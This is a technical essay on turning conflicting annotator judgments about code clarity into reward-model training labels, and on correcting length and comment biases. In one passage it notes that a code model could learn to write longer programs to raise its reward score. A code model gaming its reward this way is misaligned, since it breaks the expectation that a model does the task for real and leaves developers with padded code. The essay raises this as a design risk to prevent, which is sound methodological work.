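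Annotators who understand the question the same way can still disagree if the task leaves out context and they imagine different situations. Another Darmstadt pair contrasted bubble sort with merge sort. Two experts preferred bubble sort, which is slow on long lists. The third slightly preferred merge sort as more suitable for bigger datasets. The task didn't specify how long the lists would be. The other two experts' reasons are unknown because Mokhova and colleagues asked for reasons only when a preference was slight.

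Researchers can test whether disagreement comes from missing context by randomly splitting programmers into three groups. One group learns that the lists have about 20 items, another that they have millions, and the third learns nothing about their size. If the first two groups each agree among themselves but choose different versions of the code, the missing context caused the third group's disagreement. For judgments of clarity, the most useful facts to vary are probably who will read the code and what change is coming next.

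Annotators have to judge a pair more than once to show whether an even split comes from differing tastes or from equally clear versions. Suppose they split evenly between the nested `overdue_total` and the early skip, and see the pair again weeks later with the sides swapped. If the split reflects stable taste, everyone chooses the same version as before, but if the versions are equally clear, about half the annotators switch. About half of those who click at random also switch, but they do so even on pairs with an obvious winner.

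If a quarter of annotators switch their answer when they judge the same pair again, it could mean that half of all annotators have firm opinions and the rest are guessing, or that everyone has a leaning and follows it 85% of the time. Repeating several pairs of the same kind helps to distinguish these cases, because in the first case only the annotators who are guessing switch.

Researchers can also detect stable taste without exact repeats. In the Darmstadt dataset, an annotator with 89 pairs judged about 23 on commenting. Someone with no leaning would favor the heavily commented version in 20 or more of those only about one time in 4,000. If some annotators lean that strongly towards comments and others as strongly against them, taste explains much of the 1.93 points. If they all lean the same way, the disagreement must come from somewhere else.

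The strength of the answers also helps identify ties. On the six-point scale, a pair with answers of 2, 3 and 2 is probably close in clarity, while answers of 0, 5 and 0 suggest firm and opposite opinions.

With enough data, a statistical model can estimate several causes of disagreement at once. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide the variation in labels into item difficulty, each annotator's lasting tendencies, changes in the same person between sessions, and personal interpretations of particular items. They tried the method on a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Item difficulty had the largest effect, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, compared with 0.30 for differences between annotators and 0.22 for differences between sessions. Four people are too few to show how much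 annotators vary in general. The 73 in Darmstadt would give a much better estimate, although without repeated judgments the model can't separate a person's interpretation of one pair from a momentary lapse.

That sentence dataset, *VariErr NLI* (2024), also had a way to separate mistakes from opinions. Annotators wrote a reason for each label. Two months later they judged all the labels and reasons again, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Even without the labels rejected by the same annotators who had given them, the average item still had 1.5 different labels.

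The same procedure would work for pairs of code that annotators disagree about. If an annotator rejects the reason they gave earlier, their first choice was probably a mistake. If they accept both that reason and a colleague's reason for the opposite choice, the pair has two defensible answers.

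## Turning conflicting judgments into training labels

Suppose three annotators compare the nested `overdue_total` with the version that skips irrelevant invoices early. On a scale from −3 to 3, one calls the early skip "better" (2), another calls it "slightly better" (1), and the third finds the nested version slightly better (−1). How the dataset builder turns these answers into a label determines how strongly the reward model favors the early skip, and whether it learns from the pair at all.

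### Majority vote

By majority vote the early skip becomes "chosen", exactly as it would after a unanimous vote. This makes sense if the pair has a right answer and annotators make independent mistakes. If each annotator is right 77% of the time, the chance that a majority of three is right is

$$0.77^3 + 3 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23 \approx 0.87$$

where the first term covers three right answers and the other covers exactly two. With five annotators it rises to 92%.

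Majority voting doesn't remove errors that most annotators share. If annotators are right 85% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 5% of the time on the remaining tenth, where helpful-looking names mislead nearly everyone, their average accuracy is 77%. A majority vote of three is right on 85% of all pairs, and adding more voters can't raise that above 90%. On the misleading pairs, voting lowers accuracy from 5% to under 1%. Liu and colleagues' security comparisons had this problem. Three developers judged each pair, but they still overlooked most of the vulnerabilities.

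With an even number of annotators, the rule for breaking ties can matter as much as the votes. In MultiPref, a dataset of general chatbot answers, two screened experts judged each pair of answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that they disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so a tie-breaking rule has to decide the label for about half the dataset. One such rule would have made two annotator groups' rankings of six models only loosely related, while the opposite rule would not have.

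### Discarding split pairs

The dataset builder could instead drop the pair because the annotators disagreed. The remaining labels look cleaner but exaggerate the preference. Suppose two-thirds of programmers prefer the early skip, and the dataset contains many pairs like this one, each with three votes.

| Treatment | Share of labels for the early skip | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count every vote | 67% | 0.69 |
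| Take the majority of three | 74% | 1.05 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 89% | 2.08 |

Keeping only unanimous pairs triples the score gap but discards two-thirds of the pairs. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference. Suppose a code model initially writes each form half the time, and $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from its starting point, is 0.5. After training, it writes the early skip 80% of the time if every vote counts, 89% with majority labels and 98% with unanimous pairs only.

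### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the split. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, define it as the share of annotators who prefer one version, which is 0.67 for the early skip. With $q$ as that share and $d$ as the early skip's score minus the nested version's, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

$$L = -q \log \text{sigmoid}(d) - (1-q) \log \text{sigmoid}(-d)$$

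The loss is smallest where the predicted probability equals $q$, which corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.67/0.33) = 0.69$. If the model scores the early skip 3 points higher, the loss is 1.05 with the soft label and 0.05 with the majority label. The soft label therefore penalizes overconfidence that the majority label rewards. Entering the three votes as separate training examples has the same effect, because the average of their losses equals the soft-label loss.

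But three votes give only a rough estimate of what programmers think. A 2-to-1 result for the early skip is about as likely if half of all programmers prefer it (37.5%) as if 80% do (38.4%). A unanimous vote gives a soft label of 1, for which, again, no finite gap is best. Adding one imaginary vote to each side moderates both labels, to 0.6 for a 2-to-1 vote and 0.8 for a unanimous one.

Soft labels don't always make a reward model more accurate. Fang and colleagues trained the same small language model with soft labels and with majority labels, then tested both versions on two benchmarks of answer pairs, RewardBench and PPE-P. With MultiPref as the training data, the majority-label model did better on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but worse on PPE-P (57.1% against 59.3%). With HelpSteer3, the soft-label model did slightly better on both. Soft labels had a clearer benefit for the predicted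 probabilities, which tended to be less reliable with majority labels. In reinforcement learning, quality also declined quickly with the majority-label model but not with the soft-label model, although another reward model judged that quality.

Soft labels also don't ensure that a model's scores will distinguish contested pairs from clear ones. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref. On new pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave its higher-scoring answer an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on every vote. Using every vote made the model's predictions less confident overall, but both models scored the two answers in contested pairs about as far apart as those in pairs with clear agreement.

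### Strength of preference

The annotators also recorded how much they preferred each version. Their answers of 2, 1 and −1 average 0.67, which rounds to 1, or "slightly better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared two ways of using this strength, $m$:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \text{sigmoid}(d - m) \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \text{sigmoid}(d)$$

The margin loss subtracts the strength from the gap. With $m$ at 1, a 1-point lead for the early skip produces the same loss as a tie would without the margin. The scaled loss multiplies the usual loss by the strength, so a "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

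On RewardBench, the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5%, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the plain, margin and scaled losses reached 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. These gains are modest and come from general chatbot answers, so they show only that the strength of a preference can be useful information.

Using the rounded average with either loss still drops the dissenting vote. A dataset builder could instead apply the scaled loss to each answer separately. The votes for the early skip have weights of 2 and 1, and the vote against it has a weight of 1, so the best prediction is 75% for the early skip and the gap is 1.10. But people who use strong words freely would then have more influence than cautious ones. Dividing each person's answers by their own average strength would reduce this difference.

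### Weighting annotators by reliability

Some annotators are more careful than others, and the careful ones' votes could count for more. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate annotators' reliability without an answer key. It starts with the majority votes as provisional answers and measures how often each annotator matches them. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to the annotators who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

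For the example pair, suppose the method puts the accuracy of both people who chose the early skip at 60%, and that of the person who chose the nested version at 90%. If both versions are equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds for the early skip are

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.25$$

This means a probability of 20%, so one reliable annotator outweighs two unreliable ones.

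That 20% is the probability that the early skip is the one correct answer, not the share of programmers who prefer it. If 100 annotators, each 77% accurate, split 67 to 33 in favor of the early skip, the method gives the early skip a probability of almost 100%, even though a third of them disagree. This suits questions such as whether a function has a bug, but not questions of taste.

Like a filter based on agreement with the majority, the method can treat annotators with a minority preference as incompetent, and this can do more harm than removing them. If annotators who prefer loops match the majority so rarely that their estimated accuracy falls below 50%, the formula counts each of their votes for a loop as evidence for the comprehension.

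*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a milder model, which gives each annotator a factor that multiplies the score gap. An annotator with a factor of 1 follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and one with a factor of 0 clicks at random. This model can't reverse anyone's vote, but it can still cause the votes of people whose tastes differ from the majority's to be ignored. The repeated pairs and questions with known answers described earlier avoid this problem.

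### HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference, published in May 2025, combines these choices in a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, of which 8,857 are about code. According to Lambert, Nvidia's HelpSteer series contains the largest human preference datasets released in recent years.

Wang and colleagues took the coding requests from conversations that people had with ChatGPT before April 2023 and shared publicly. For each request, two of 17 language models each wrote an answer. About 38% of the comparisons involve Python and 23% involve JavaScript, HTML or CSS. The answers average 2,101 characters and typically contain explanations as well as code, so annotators also judged prose.

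Three to five software engineers graded each pair of answers from −3 to 3, excluding 0, and each explained their grade in 10 to 50 words. The instructions told them to consider whether the code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed an established coding style. But they were to put overall helpfulness first, correctness second and clarity third. If two answers seemed tied, they were supposed to slightly prefer the shorter one.

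The labels therefore measure overall preference, of which clarity is one part. Of the written reasons for the code pairs, 55% contained words about correctness, such as "error" or "incomplete", and 54% contained words that Wang and colleagues associate with coherence, such as "clear" or "structure". Many contained both. The 54% figure overstates how often the reasons concerned code clarity, because the word list includes "relevant" and "format", and "clear" may refer to the explanation.

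A reward model trained only on the code pairs did poorly on code benchmarks, picking the better answer in 65.5% of cases on RM-Bench and 54.8% on JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect the scores were low because the benchmarks test only correctness, while their annotators also considered comments and style. For training a reward model on clarity, the problem is that many of the labels reflect correctness. The annotators rated each answer's correctness separately, so selecting pairs with equal correctness ratings would better approximate clarity judgments.

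The filter described earlier keeps the three closest answers and drops the pair if those three differ by more than 2 points. Wang and colleagues also removed every pair that at least one annotator had marked "neither response is valid". The rounded average of the three answers became the label. Pairs labeled 0 stayed in the public dataset but weren't used to train the reward models.

These rules discard the `overdue_total` pair because 2 and −1 are 3 points apart. The pair still wouldn't have reached training if everyone had chosen "slightly better" for the version they preferred, because 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0. In fact, no pair with a 2-to-1 split among the three remaining answers can reach training. Opposite answers that differ by at most 2 points must be 1 and −1, and the average of any three such answers rounds to 0 when they are split 2 to 1.

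A fourth vote of "slightly better" for the early skip would make the filter drop the −1 instead, and the pair would enter training as a unanimous preference.

### Why filtering inflates agreement

Keeping the answers that agree most raises kappa even if annotators are guessing, so the weighted kappa of 0.897 for the filtered code pairs is weaker evidence than usual that annotators almost always agree.

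If five people each flip a coin to choose between two versions of the code, at least three will choose the same one. A dataset builder who keeps three matching votes for every pair of versions therefore finds perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, although the votes contain no information about the code. Before filtering, any two people would have agreed half the time and kappa would have been 0.

The same thing happens on the scale from −3 to 3. Among five answers, at least three must favor the same version, and answers on the same side differ by at most 2 points. The rule against large disagreements therefore can't remove any pair with five answers.

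With only three answers per pair, the rule removes some pairs but also creates agreement among those it keeps. If people choose among the six answers at random, 28% of pairs pass the rule. The weighted kappa for those pairs is 0.83, or 0.76 if the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point instead of two. The baseline depends on how often people use each answer, but a kappa of 0.897 is much less impressive when random answers can produce one around 0.8.

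HelpSteer2-Preference, the predecessor that used the same procedure, shows the effect of filtering on real answers. The weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after filtering, and to 0.878 once Wang and colleagues also excluded the pairs that rounded to 0. The unfiltered value of 0.489, which is still above chance, describes the annotators' agreement much better than 0.878. Zhang and colleagues found values of 0.268 and 0.389 for unfiltered judgments in two other general datasets.

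Dataset builders should report agreement on all the original votes, how often people used each answer, how many people judged each pair, and how many pairs each filter removed. If they filter the data for training, they can check the result by asking new annotators to judge a random sample of all the pairs, including the discarded ones. The share of new answers that match the final label shows how well the label predicts another programmer's opinion. In the coin-flip example, this share would be 50%.

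Publishing each annotator's votes would let others use a different method to turn them into labels. *Whose Gold?* notes that few preference datasets with several annotators per pair release individual votes.

### What a single score hides

Even with every vote included, a standard reward model gives each program one score for all readers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the annotators but isn't part of the model's input, such as an annotator's experience or the criterion they had in mind.

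When judgments depend on context hidden from the reward model, Bradley-Terry training provably ranks alternatives by Borda count, a voting rule that averages how often each alternative beats the others. The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each alternative any score. Under this rule, adding a bad version of the code to the dataset can change which of two good versions ranks higher.

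For example, annotators might rank the clarity of three ways to count even numbers: a comprehension, a loop with good names, and a loop with single-letter names. Experts, who make up 60% of the annotators, rank them in that order, clearest first. Novices put the loop with good names first, the loop with single-letter names second, and the comprehension last.

| Version | Against the comprehension | Against the loop with good names | Against the loop with single letters | Average |
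|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Loop with good names | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Loop with single letters | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The loop with good names gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the comprehension to it. If the dataset didn't include the single-letter version, the comprehension would get the highest score.

Votes also don't measure how much each person gains or loses. If the comprehension saves each expert 10 seconds but slows each novice down by a minute, the loop saves time on average, yet the comprehension still wins the direct comparison 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also found that ordinary training does rank alternatives correctly by average benefit when people's disagreement follows the same random pattern for every alternative.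 That condition is plausible for small differences in taste, but not for notation that some readers know and others don't.

### One standard or several

The best argument for a single standard is practical. A code model usually writes one version of a function for many readers, so some compromise is unavoidable. A shared score lets every vote contribute to that compromise and works with the usual training methods. However, the score doesn't show which readers the compromise hurts. Annotators who realize how the votes are combined may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do under Borda count.

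The alternative is to give the reward model some of the missing context. If the two people who chose the early skip are experienced and the third is new to Python, the model could take the reader's experience as an input. It would then learn to predict that experienced readers prefer the early skip and beginners prefer the nested version. The developer can choose the intended reader when training the code model.

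This needs far more data. If 30% of annotators are beginners and three randomly chosen people judge each pair, about a third of the pairs have no vote from a beginner. The dataset builder also has to know which differences between people matter, and someone has to decide whose preferences the code model should follow.

A model can't identify the groups from anonymous votes alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that two-way comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotators, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. A 60-to-40 vote could come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from many people with the same slight preference. If each annotator compared all three pairs among three versions, their choices would provide such rankings, as long as they were consistent.

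A model can account for individual annotators without representing their different tastes. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a study of decisions in mental healthcare, gives each expert two adjustments to correct for personal habits in using a numerical scale, but still produces one set of preferences for everyone. This approach would help with strict and lenient raters of code, but it wouldn't show that beginners and experts want different things.

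Conditioning on the criterion avoids sorting people into groups. For example, all three annotators may find the early skip easier to read, while two of them think the nested version is easier to change. Asking both questions gives a 3-to-0 label for the early skip on readability and a 2-to-1 label for the nested version on maintainability, and the model can learn a score for each criterion.

Asking separate questions makes each pair more expensive to judge, but not every pair may need them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network to produce both an overall preference score and separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The preference labels and detailed ratings can come from different answers. With the same detailed ratings, their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter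 baseline. A clarity dataset could combine many overall votes with a smaller set of detailed ratings.

### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can also represent disagreement without knowing where it comes from. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the loss for a vote that prefers A to B is

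$$L = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve.

They tested this on chatbot comparisons where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The average scores explained 89% of the variation when the model learned from only the helpfulness votes, 77% when it learned from only the harmlessness votes, and 53% when it learned from both. The drop revealed the mixed criteria even though the model wasn't given the criterion behind each vote. A dataset builder could run the same check on answers to "easier to read" and "easier to change".

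The predicted range is also useful in training. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the low end of its range, which penalizes answers that do badly under one of the criteria. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One version of their method did so 13% of the time, but was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness. For code, scoring by the low end would favor versions that few readers find unclear, although it could give a handful of unusual opinions too much influence.

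Votes alone don't determine the size of the range. A 67% preference fits both a difference in means of 0.43 with a combined standard deviation of 1 and a difference of 4.3 with a standard deviation of 10. Fang and colleagues proved that two additional yes-or-no labels per answer solve this problem. One records whether the answer exceeds a low standard of quality, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. For code, annotators could say whether a version is clear enough to accept, and whether it is exceptionally clear. Suppose the two standards are at 0 and 1 on the score scale, and 90% of annotators say yes to the first question and 30% to the second. The version's mean is then 0.71 and its standard deviation is 0.55.

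With these labels, Fang and colleagues' models mostly beat ordinary ones. On the HelpSteer3 data, the best result on RewardBench was 83.8%, compared with 79.4% for soft labels alone. But the quality labels came from other AI models, so some of the improvement may come from those models' judgments rather than from a better representation of disagreement.

A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't distinguish two opposing camps from a broad spread of opinion. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead gives each possible rating its own probability, which allows two peaks. The nested `overdue_total` could have high probabilities for 2 and 4 and a low probability for 3. However, a wide or two-peaked prediction may also mean that the model was trained on too little similar code, so it doesn't prove that programmers disagree.

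For most clarity datasets, soft labels from the unfiltered votes are the best starting point because they preserve disagreement at no extra cost. Separate scores for different groups of readers are worth the expense if repeated judgments show that the groups consistently prefer different code and the developer knows which group will maintain the code.

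## How length and comments sway judgments

Soft labels preserve any bias that annotators share, as well as their disagreements. Length and comments are likely sources of shared bias because people notice both before reading any code. They are surface features, meaning visible properties that can sway a judgment regardless of how clear the code is. But both can also make code clearer, so a dataset builder can't simply remove their influence.

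### Comments and extra lines that help, and ones that don't

Of the two comments suggested earlier for `overdue_total`, "An invoice due today is not late yet" explains a choice that could otherwise look like a mistake, while "add the amount to the total" only makes the function look more carefully written.

Extra lines differ in the same way. Here are a compact version of the function, a version with explicit steps, and a padded one:

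```python
# Compact
def overdue_total(invoices, today):
    return sum(i.amount for i in invoices if not i.paid and i.due < today)

# Explicit steps
def overdue_total(invoices, today):
    unpaid = [i for i in invoices if not i.paid]
    overdue = [i for i in unpaid if i.due < today]
    return sum(i.amount for i in overdue)

# Padded
def overdue_total(invoices, today):
    result = sum(i.amount for i in invoices if not i.paid and i.due < today)
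    final_result = result
    return final_result
```

The explicit and padded versions are both two lines longer than the compact one, so they can't be told apart by line count. The explicit version names each intermediate result, so a reader can check one condition at a time. The padded version keeps the dense line and adds a second name for the same number.

### What comments do to readers

In *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension*, Börstler and Paech (2016) took five Java methods from open-source projects and prepared three versions of each: one with useful comments, one with redundant comments that only repeat the code, and one with no comments inside the method. For example, the useful comment "Add all available analysis data (sublines)" became "Add sublines" in the redundant version. Each of 104 students saw one version of every method and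 rated its readability from 1 to 5. The students then saw the method again with some of the code blanked out and tried to fill in the gaps.

These are the average ratings, calculated from the published results for each version:

| Method | Useful comments | Redundant comments | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (22 lines) | 2.71 | 2.86 | 2.59 |
| 2 (54 lines) | 2.52 | 2.29 | 2.32 |
| 3 (46 lines) | 3.18 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
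| 4 (36 lines) | 2.86 | 2.97 | 2.48 |
| 5 (36 lines) | 3.25 | 2.66 | 2.84 |
| All | 2.95 | 2.67 | 2.52 |

Comments had a statistically significant effect on the ratings but not on the gap-filling scores, which averaged between 43% and 45% in all three comment conditions. Students rated the version with redundant comments highest for two of the five methods, and Börstler and Paech suspect that they responded more to the presence of comments than to their quality.

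The table only partly supports that suspicion. Redundant comments raised the overall average by 0.15 points, about a third of the gain from useful ones. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point, a difference of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. On method 5, students rated the version with redundant comments lower than the version with none. The gap-filling test is also limited because it mostly measures whether people can reconstruct particular statements, while a good comment explains their purpose.

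In *Replication of a Study about the Impact of Method Chaining and Comments*, Sampaio and Sampaio (2024) repeated the experiment with nearly all the students in a programming course and got the opposite result. Comments made no significant difference to how readable the students found the code, but they did affect comprehension. So the idea that comments improve ratings without improving understanding rests on one experiment, which this replication contradicts.

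Comments can help a great deal when code is hard to work out without them. Ribeiro and Travassos (2018), in *Attributes Influencing the Reading and Comprehension of Source Code*, gave 38 students printed Python snippets with a question about each. On one snippet, 17 of 20 students answered correctly with comments and 2 of 18 without. On another, all 18 students with comments answered correctly, as did 13 of the 20 without. However, the comments described what the code did, so they may have given away the answers. Ribeiro and Travassos also told the students that everything in the code box counted, which probably made them read the comments more carefully than usual.

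*The effect of comments on program comprehension* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 20 computer science students worked out the output of 12 Java programs. Each student saw half the programs with a comment on nearly every line and half without comments. On a score that combined speed and correct answers, comments changed performance by anywhere from −30% to +34%.

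The biggest gain was on a program that lists prime numbers, where correct answers rose from 60% to 100% and the average time fell from 339 to 189 seconds. The biggest loss was on a program that finds a peak in a list, where correct answers fell from 70% to 30% and the average time rose from 191 to 272 seconds. With about ten students per version, some of this variation is due to chance.

The students' opinions didn't follow their performance, which is the most important result for preference data. They rated the peak-finding program slightly easier with comments (2.5 on a 5-point difficulty scale, against 2.7 without), although fewer of them solved that version. On another program where comments lowered performance, they rated the comments' contribution at 3.7 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.9 for the prime-number program. An annotator who reads code without having to work out its output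 has even less chance to notice that a comment didn't help.

All these participants were students. Abdelsalam and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 277 people, most of them professional developers, did small programming tasks. Chin and Holmes (2026) report in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”* that these participants considered comments helpful, but comments affected neither their readability ratings nor their comprehension. If that holds for professional annotators, their bias towards comments may be smaller than the students' opinions suggest. Any estimate of that bias would need to be measured on the annotators who will do the work.

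### What length does to readers

Börstler and Paech also varied code length by splitting method chains, which are series of calls joined in one statement, such as `reader.nextLine().trim().toLowerCase()`. They made a second version of each method with its longer chains split into separate statements, which lengthened four of the five methods. The average rating was 2.73 with the chains intact and 2.70 with them split, and neither the ratings nor the gap-filling scores differed significantly.

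A programmer's experience may matter more than the code's length. Ribeiro and Travassos gave students either a shorter or a longer version of two snippets. The longer versions spelled out steps, such as by using more `if` conditions in place of complicated arithmetic. Novices tended to find the longer code more readable, and more experienced students the shorter code, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Their published counts add up to 31 correct answers out of 38 for the shorter versions and the same for the longer ones, so a preference for either length may have been a matter of taste, though the test was small.

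The evidence that people favour length is stronger for ordinary text than for code. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, report that formatting and length significantly affect which answers people prefer on Chatbot Arena, a website where they vote between two chatbot answers. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed machine-written answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short.

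These results may not carry over to code. A longer chatbot answer can contain more information, but two functions that pass the same tests do the same job, so annotators would need some other reason to prefer the longer one. Disagreement about length also contributed to about four in ten of the conflicting preferences that Zhang and colleagues examined. A code dataset could therefore be biased towards longer code or shorter code, or include two groups of annotators with opposite biases.

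### Datasets that assume opposite answers

Some developers decide how length and comments should count before anyone votes. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) train code models to follow six preferences, including conciseness, correctness and security. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference are told to check whether the code has enough comments to be readable. A conciseness rule would tend to count against the explicit version of `overdue_total`, while HelpSteer3-Preference's instructions would tend to favor a version with a comment. Merging datasets built on such different assumptions produces a compromise between them that no programmer chose.

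Liu and colleagues took a third approach and removed comments from much of their data. They argue that comments written by a language model can make faulty code seem correct. For evidence, they used models rather than people, training two language models to pick the better of two programs, once with comments in the training and test data and once without. Including comments lowered average accuracy from 75.7% to 70.4% for the larger model and from 73.5% to 69.1% for the smaller one.

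The two models' results don't fit one simple explanation. The larger model's accuracy fell most on correctness, from 63.0% to 52.1%, as one would expect if comments disguised bugs. The smaller model got slightly better at judging correctness but fell from 91.8% to 79.2% on security. The test covered correctness, speed and security, which comments don't affect. Comments can affect clarity, so a result that justifies removing them from Liu and colleagues' data doesn't justify removing them from a clarity dataset.

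### When a comment outweighs clearer code

Suppose annotators compare a function with a copy that has the same code plus a few redundant comments, and they choose the commented copy 70% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the comments are worth

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

points. Now suppose that someone writes a better version of the function, without comments, and that its code is clearer by 0.5 points. It would beat the uncommented original 62% of the time. Against the commented copy, the gap is 0.5 − 0.85 = −0.35, so the clearer code wins only about 41% of comparisons.

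A majority vote makes this worse, as it does any error that most annotators share. With three annotators, the clearer version wins only 37% of the time.

### Twin pairs

The most direct way to measure the bias is to deliberately collect comparisons like the one in this example. A twin pair shows the same code with and without comments, so the code itself can't explain a preference. If 70% of 100 independent judgments favor the commented version, the value of the comments is probably between 0.42 and 1.27 points. With 1,000 judgments and the same 70% preference, the range narrows to between 0.71 and 0.98.

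Comparing a snippet with a single commented copy can't separate bias from real help, because the comments may make the code clearer. Börstler and Paech's three versions, with no comments, redundant comments and useful comments, make it possible to separate the two. Suppose redundant comments beat no comments 70% of the time, and useful comments beat no comments 80% of the time. Useful comments then add 1.39 points on a log-odds scale, of which 0.85 comes from having comments at all and 0.54 from what they explain. As a check, annotators can compare the two commented copies directly, and the useful one should win about 63% of the time.

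Someone still has to decide which comments are redundant, and what is obvious to an expert may be new to a beginner. The value also varies with the code, as the five Java methods show, so the twins need to cover many functions. Annotators will also notice the comment in a twin pair because it is the only difference, and some will answer with their general opinion of comments. In an ordinary comparison, a comment may sway them without their noticing, so the size of the effect could differ.

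An easier alternative is to remove all comments before anyone judges the code. This eliminates the bias from the labels, but a comment like the one about the due date then gets no credit, and the reward model has no basis for scoring commented code. When Liu and colleagues tested their comment-free models on commented programs, accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for the larger model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the smaller one.

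Developers can avoid that mismatch by also deleting comments from the programs that the reward model scores while it trains the code model. Comments then don't affect the reward, so the code model should keep commenting roughly as it did before this training. This is a reasonable fallback for a team that can't afford twins, provided the model's original commenting was acceptable.

### Pairs of equal length

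A dataset builder can keep length from influencing the labels by selecting only pairs in which both versions have about the same number of lines. For example, the nested and early-skip versions of `overdue_total` have seven lines each. But this rule excludes every comparison between the compact version and the one with explicit steps, so the reward model would learn nothing about whether to spell out steps, which is one of the main choices that affect clarity.

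Matching also does not constrain how the reward model scores length. If the two versions in every training pair are equally long, a model that adds a point for every extra line fits the labels as well as one that ignores length. The code model might then learn to write longer programs to get a higher score. Mixing in pairs of padded and unpadded code prevents this, because annotators can choose the unpadded version.

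Programs with the same number of lines can still differ in other ways. Chin and Holmes measured 604,000 methods from 49 large software projects. In one project, TensorFlow, the middle half of short methods had 10 to 29 identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on). They also found that commented methods tend to be more complex than uncommented methods with the same number of lines. Matching existing programs on length may therefore still pair complicated commented code with simple uncommented code.

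### Separate questions about comments and structure

Annotators could instead answer one question about the structure of the code and another about its comments. Each set of answers would train a separate score, and developers could decide how much weight to give each score.

Scoring comments and structure separately works only if people can set the comments aside when they judge the structure. When Wu and Aji had different qualities of chatbot answers scored separately, language models' judgments improved significantly, especially on factual accuracy, but crowd workers' judgments did not. In a study by Schnappinger and colleagues, professionals also gave closely related answers to five questions about each Java class.

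Hiding the comments while annotators judge the code's structure is more reliable than asking them to ignore the comments. But if the same annotators judge the comments afterward, they have already worked out the code, so a comment that would have saved them a minute looks obvious. It is better to have different people judge the comments, and to show them the comments from the start, as a future reader would see them.

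### A correction in the formula

The remaining remedy leaves the pairs alone and adds terms for length and comments to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big((r_A-r_B) + \gamma_L(\ell_A-\ell_B) + \gamma_C(c_A-c_B)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of lines of code, $c$ is the number of comments, and $\gamma_L$ and $\gamma_C$ are the points annotators give for each additional line and comment, respectively. After fitting the formula, developers keep the scores $r$ and drop the other terms. If one redundant comment is worth 0.85 points, dropping the comment term restores the 0.5-point lead of the clearer function, which won 41% of its comparisons.

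Chatbot rankings already correct for length. The research group LMSYS (2024) added the difference in length between two answers to the regression behind Chatbot Arena's scores, to separate style from substance. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that is based on people's votes and corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar regression to a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. The correction brought the results closer to Chatbot Arena's and made it harder to gain points by writing longer answers. This is evidence about the model judge's bias, but the Chatbot Arena votes used for comparison come from people and are also affected by length.

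Applying the method to a reward model for code raises a problem that the rankings don't have. Each chatbot in a ranking has one score but writes many answers of different lengths, so the regression can compare its long answers with its short ones. A reward model takes the program as input and can count the comments itself. It can add 0.85 points per comment to $r$ while $\gamma_C$ stays at zero, and every prediction will be the same as if the bonus were in $\gamma_C$, so developers can't tell from the votes where the bonus belongs. They have to estimate $\gamma_C$ separately, for example from twins with redundant comments, and hold it fixed while they train the reward model.

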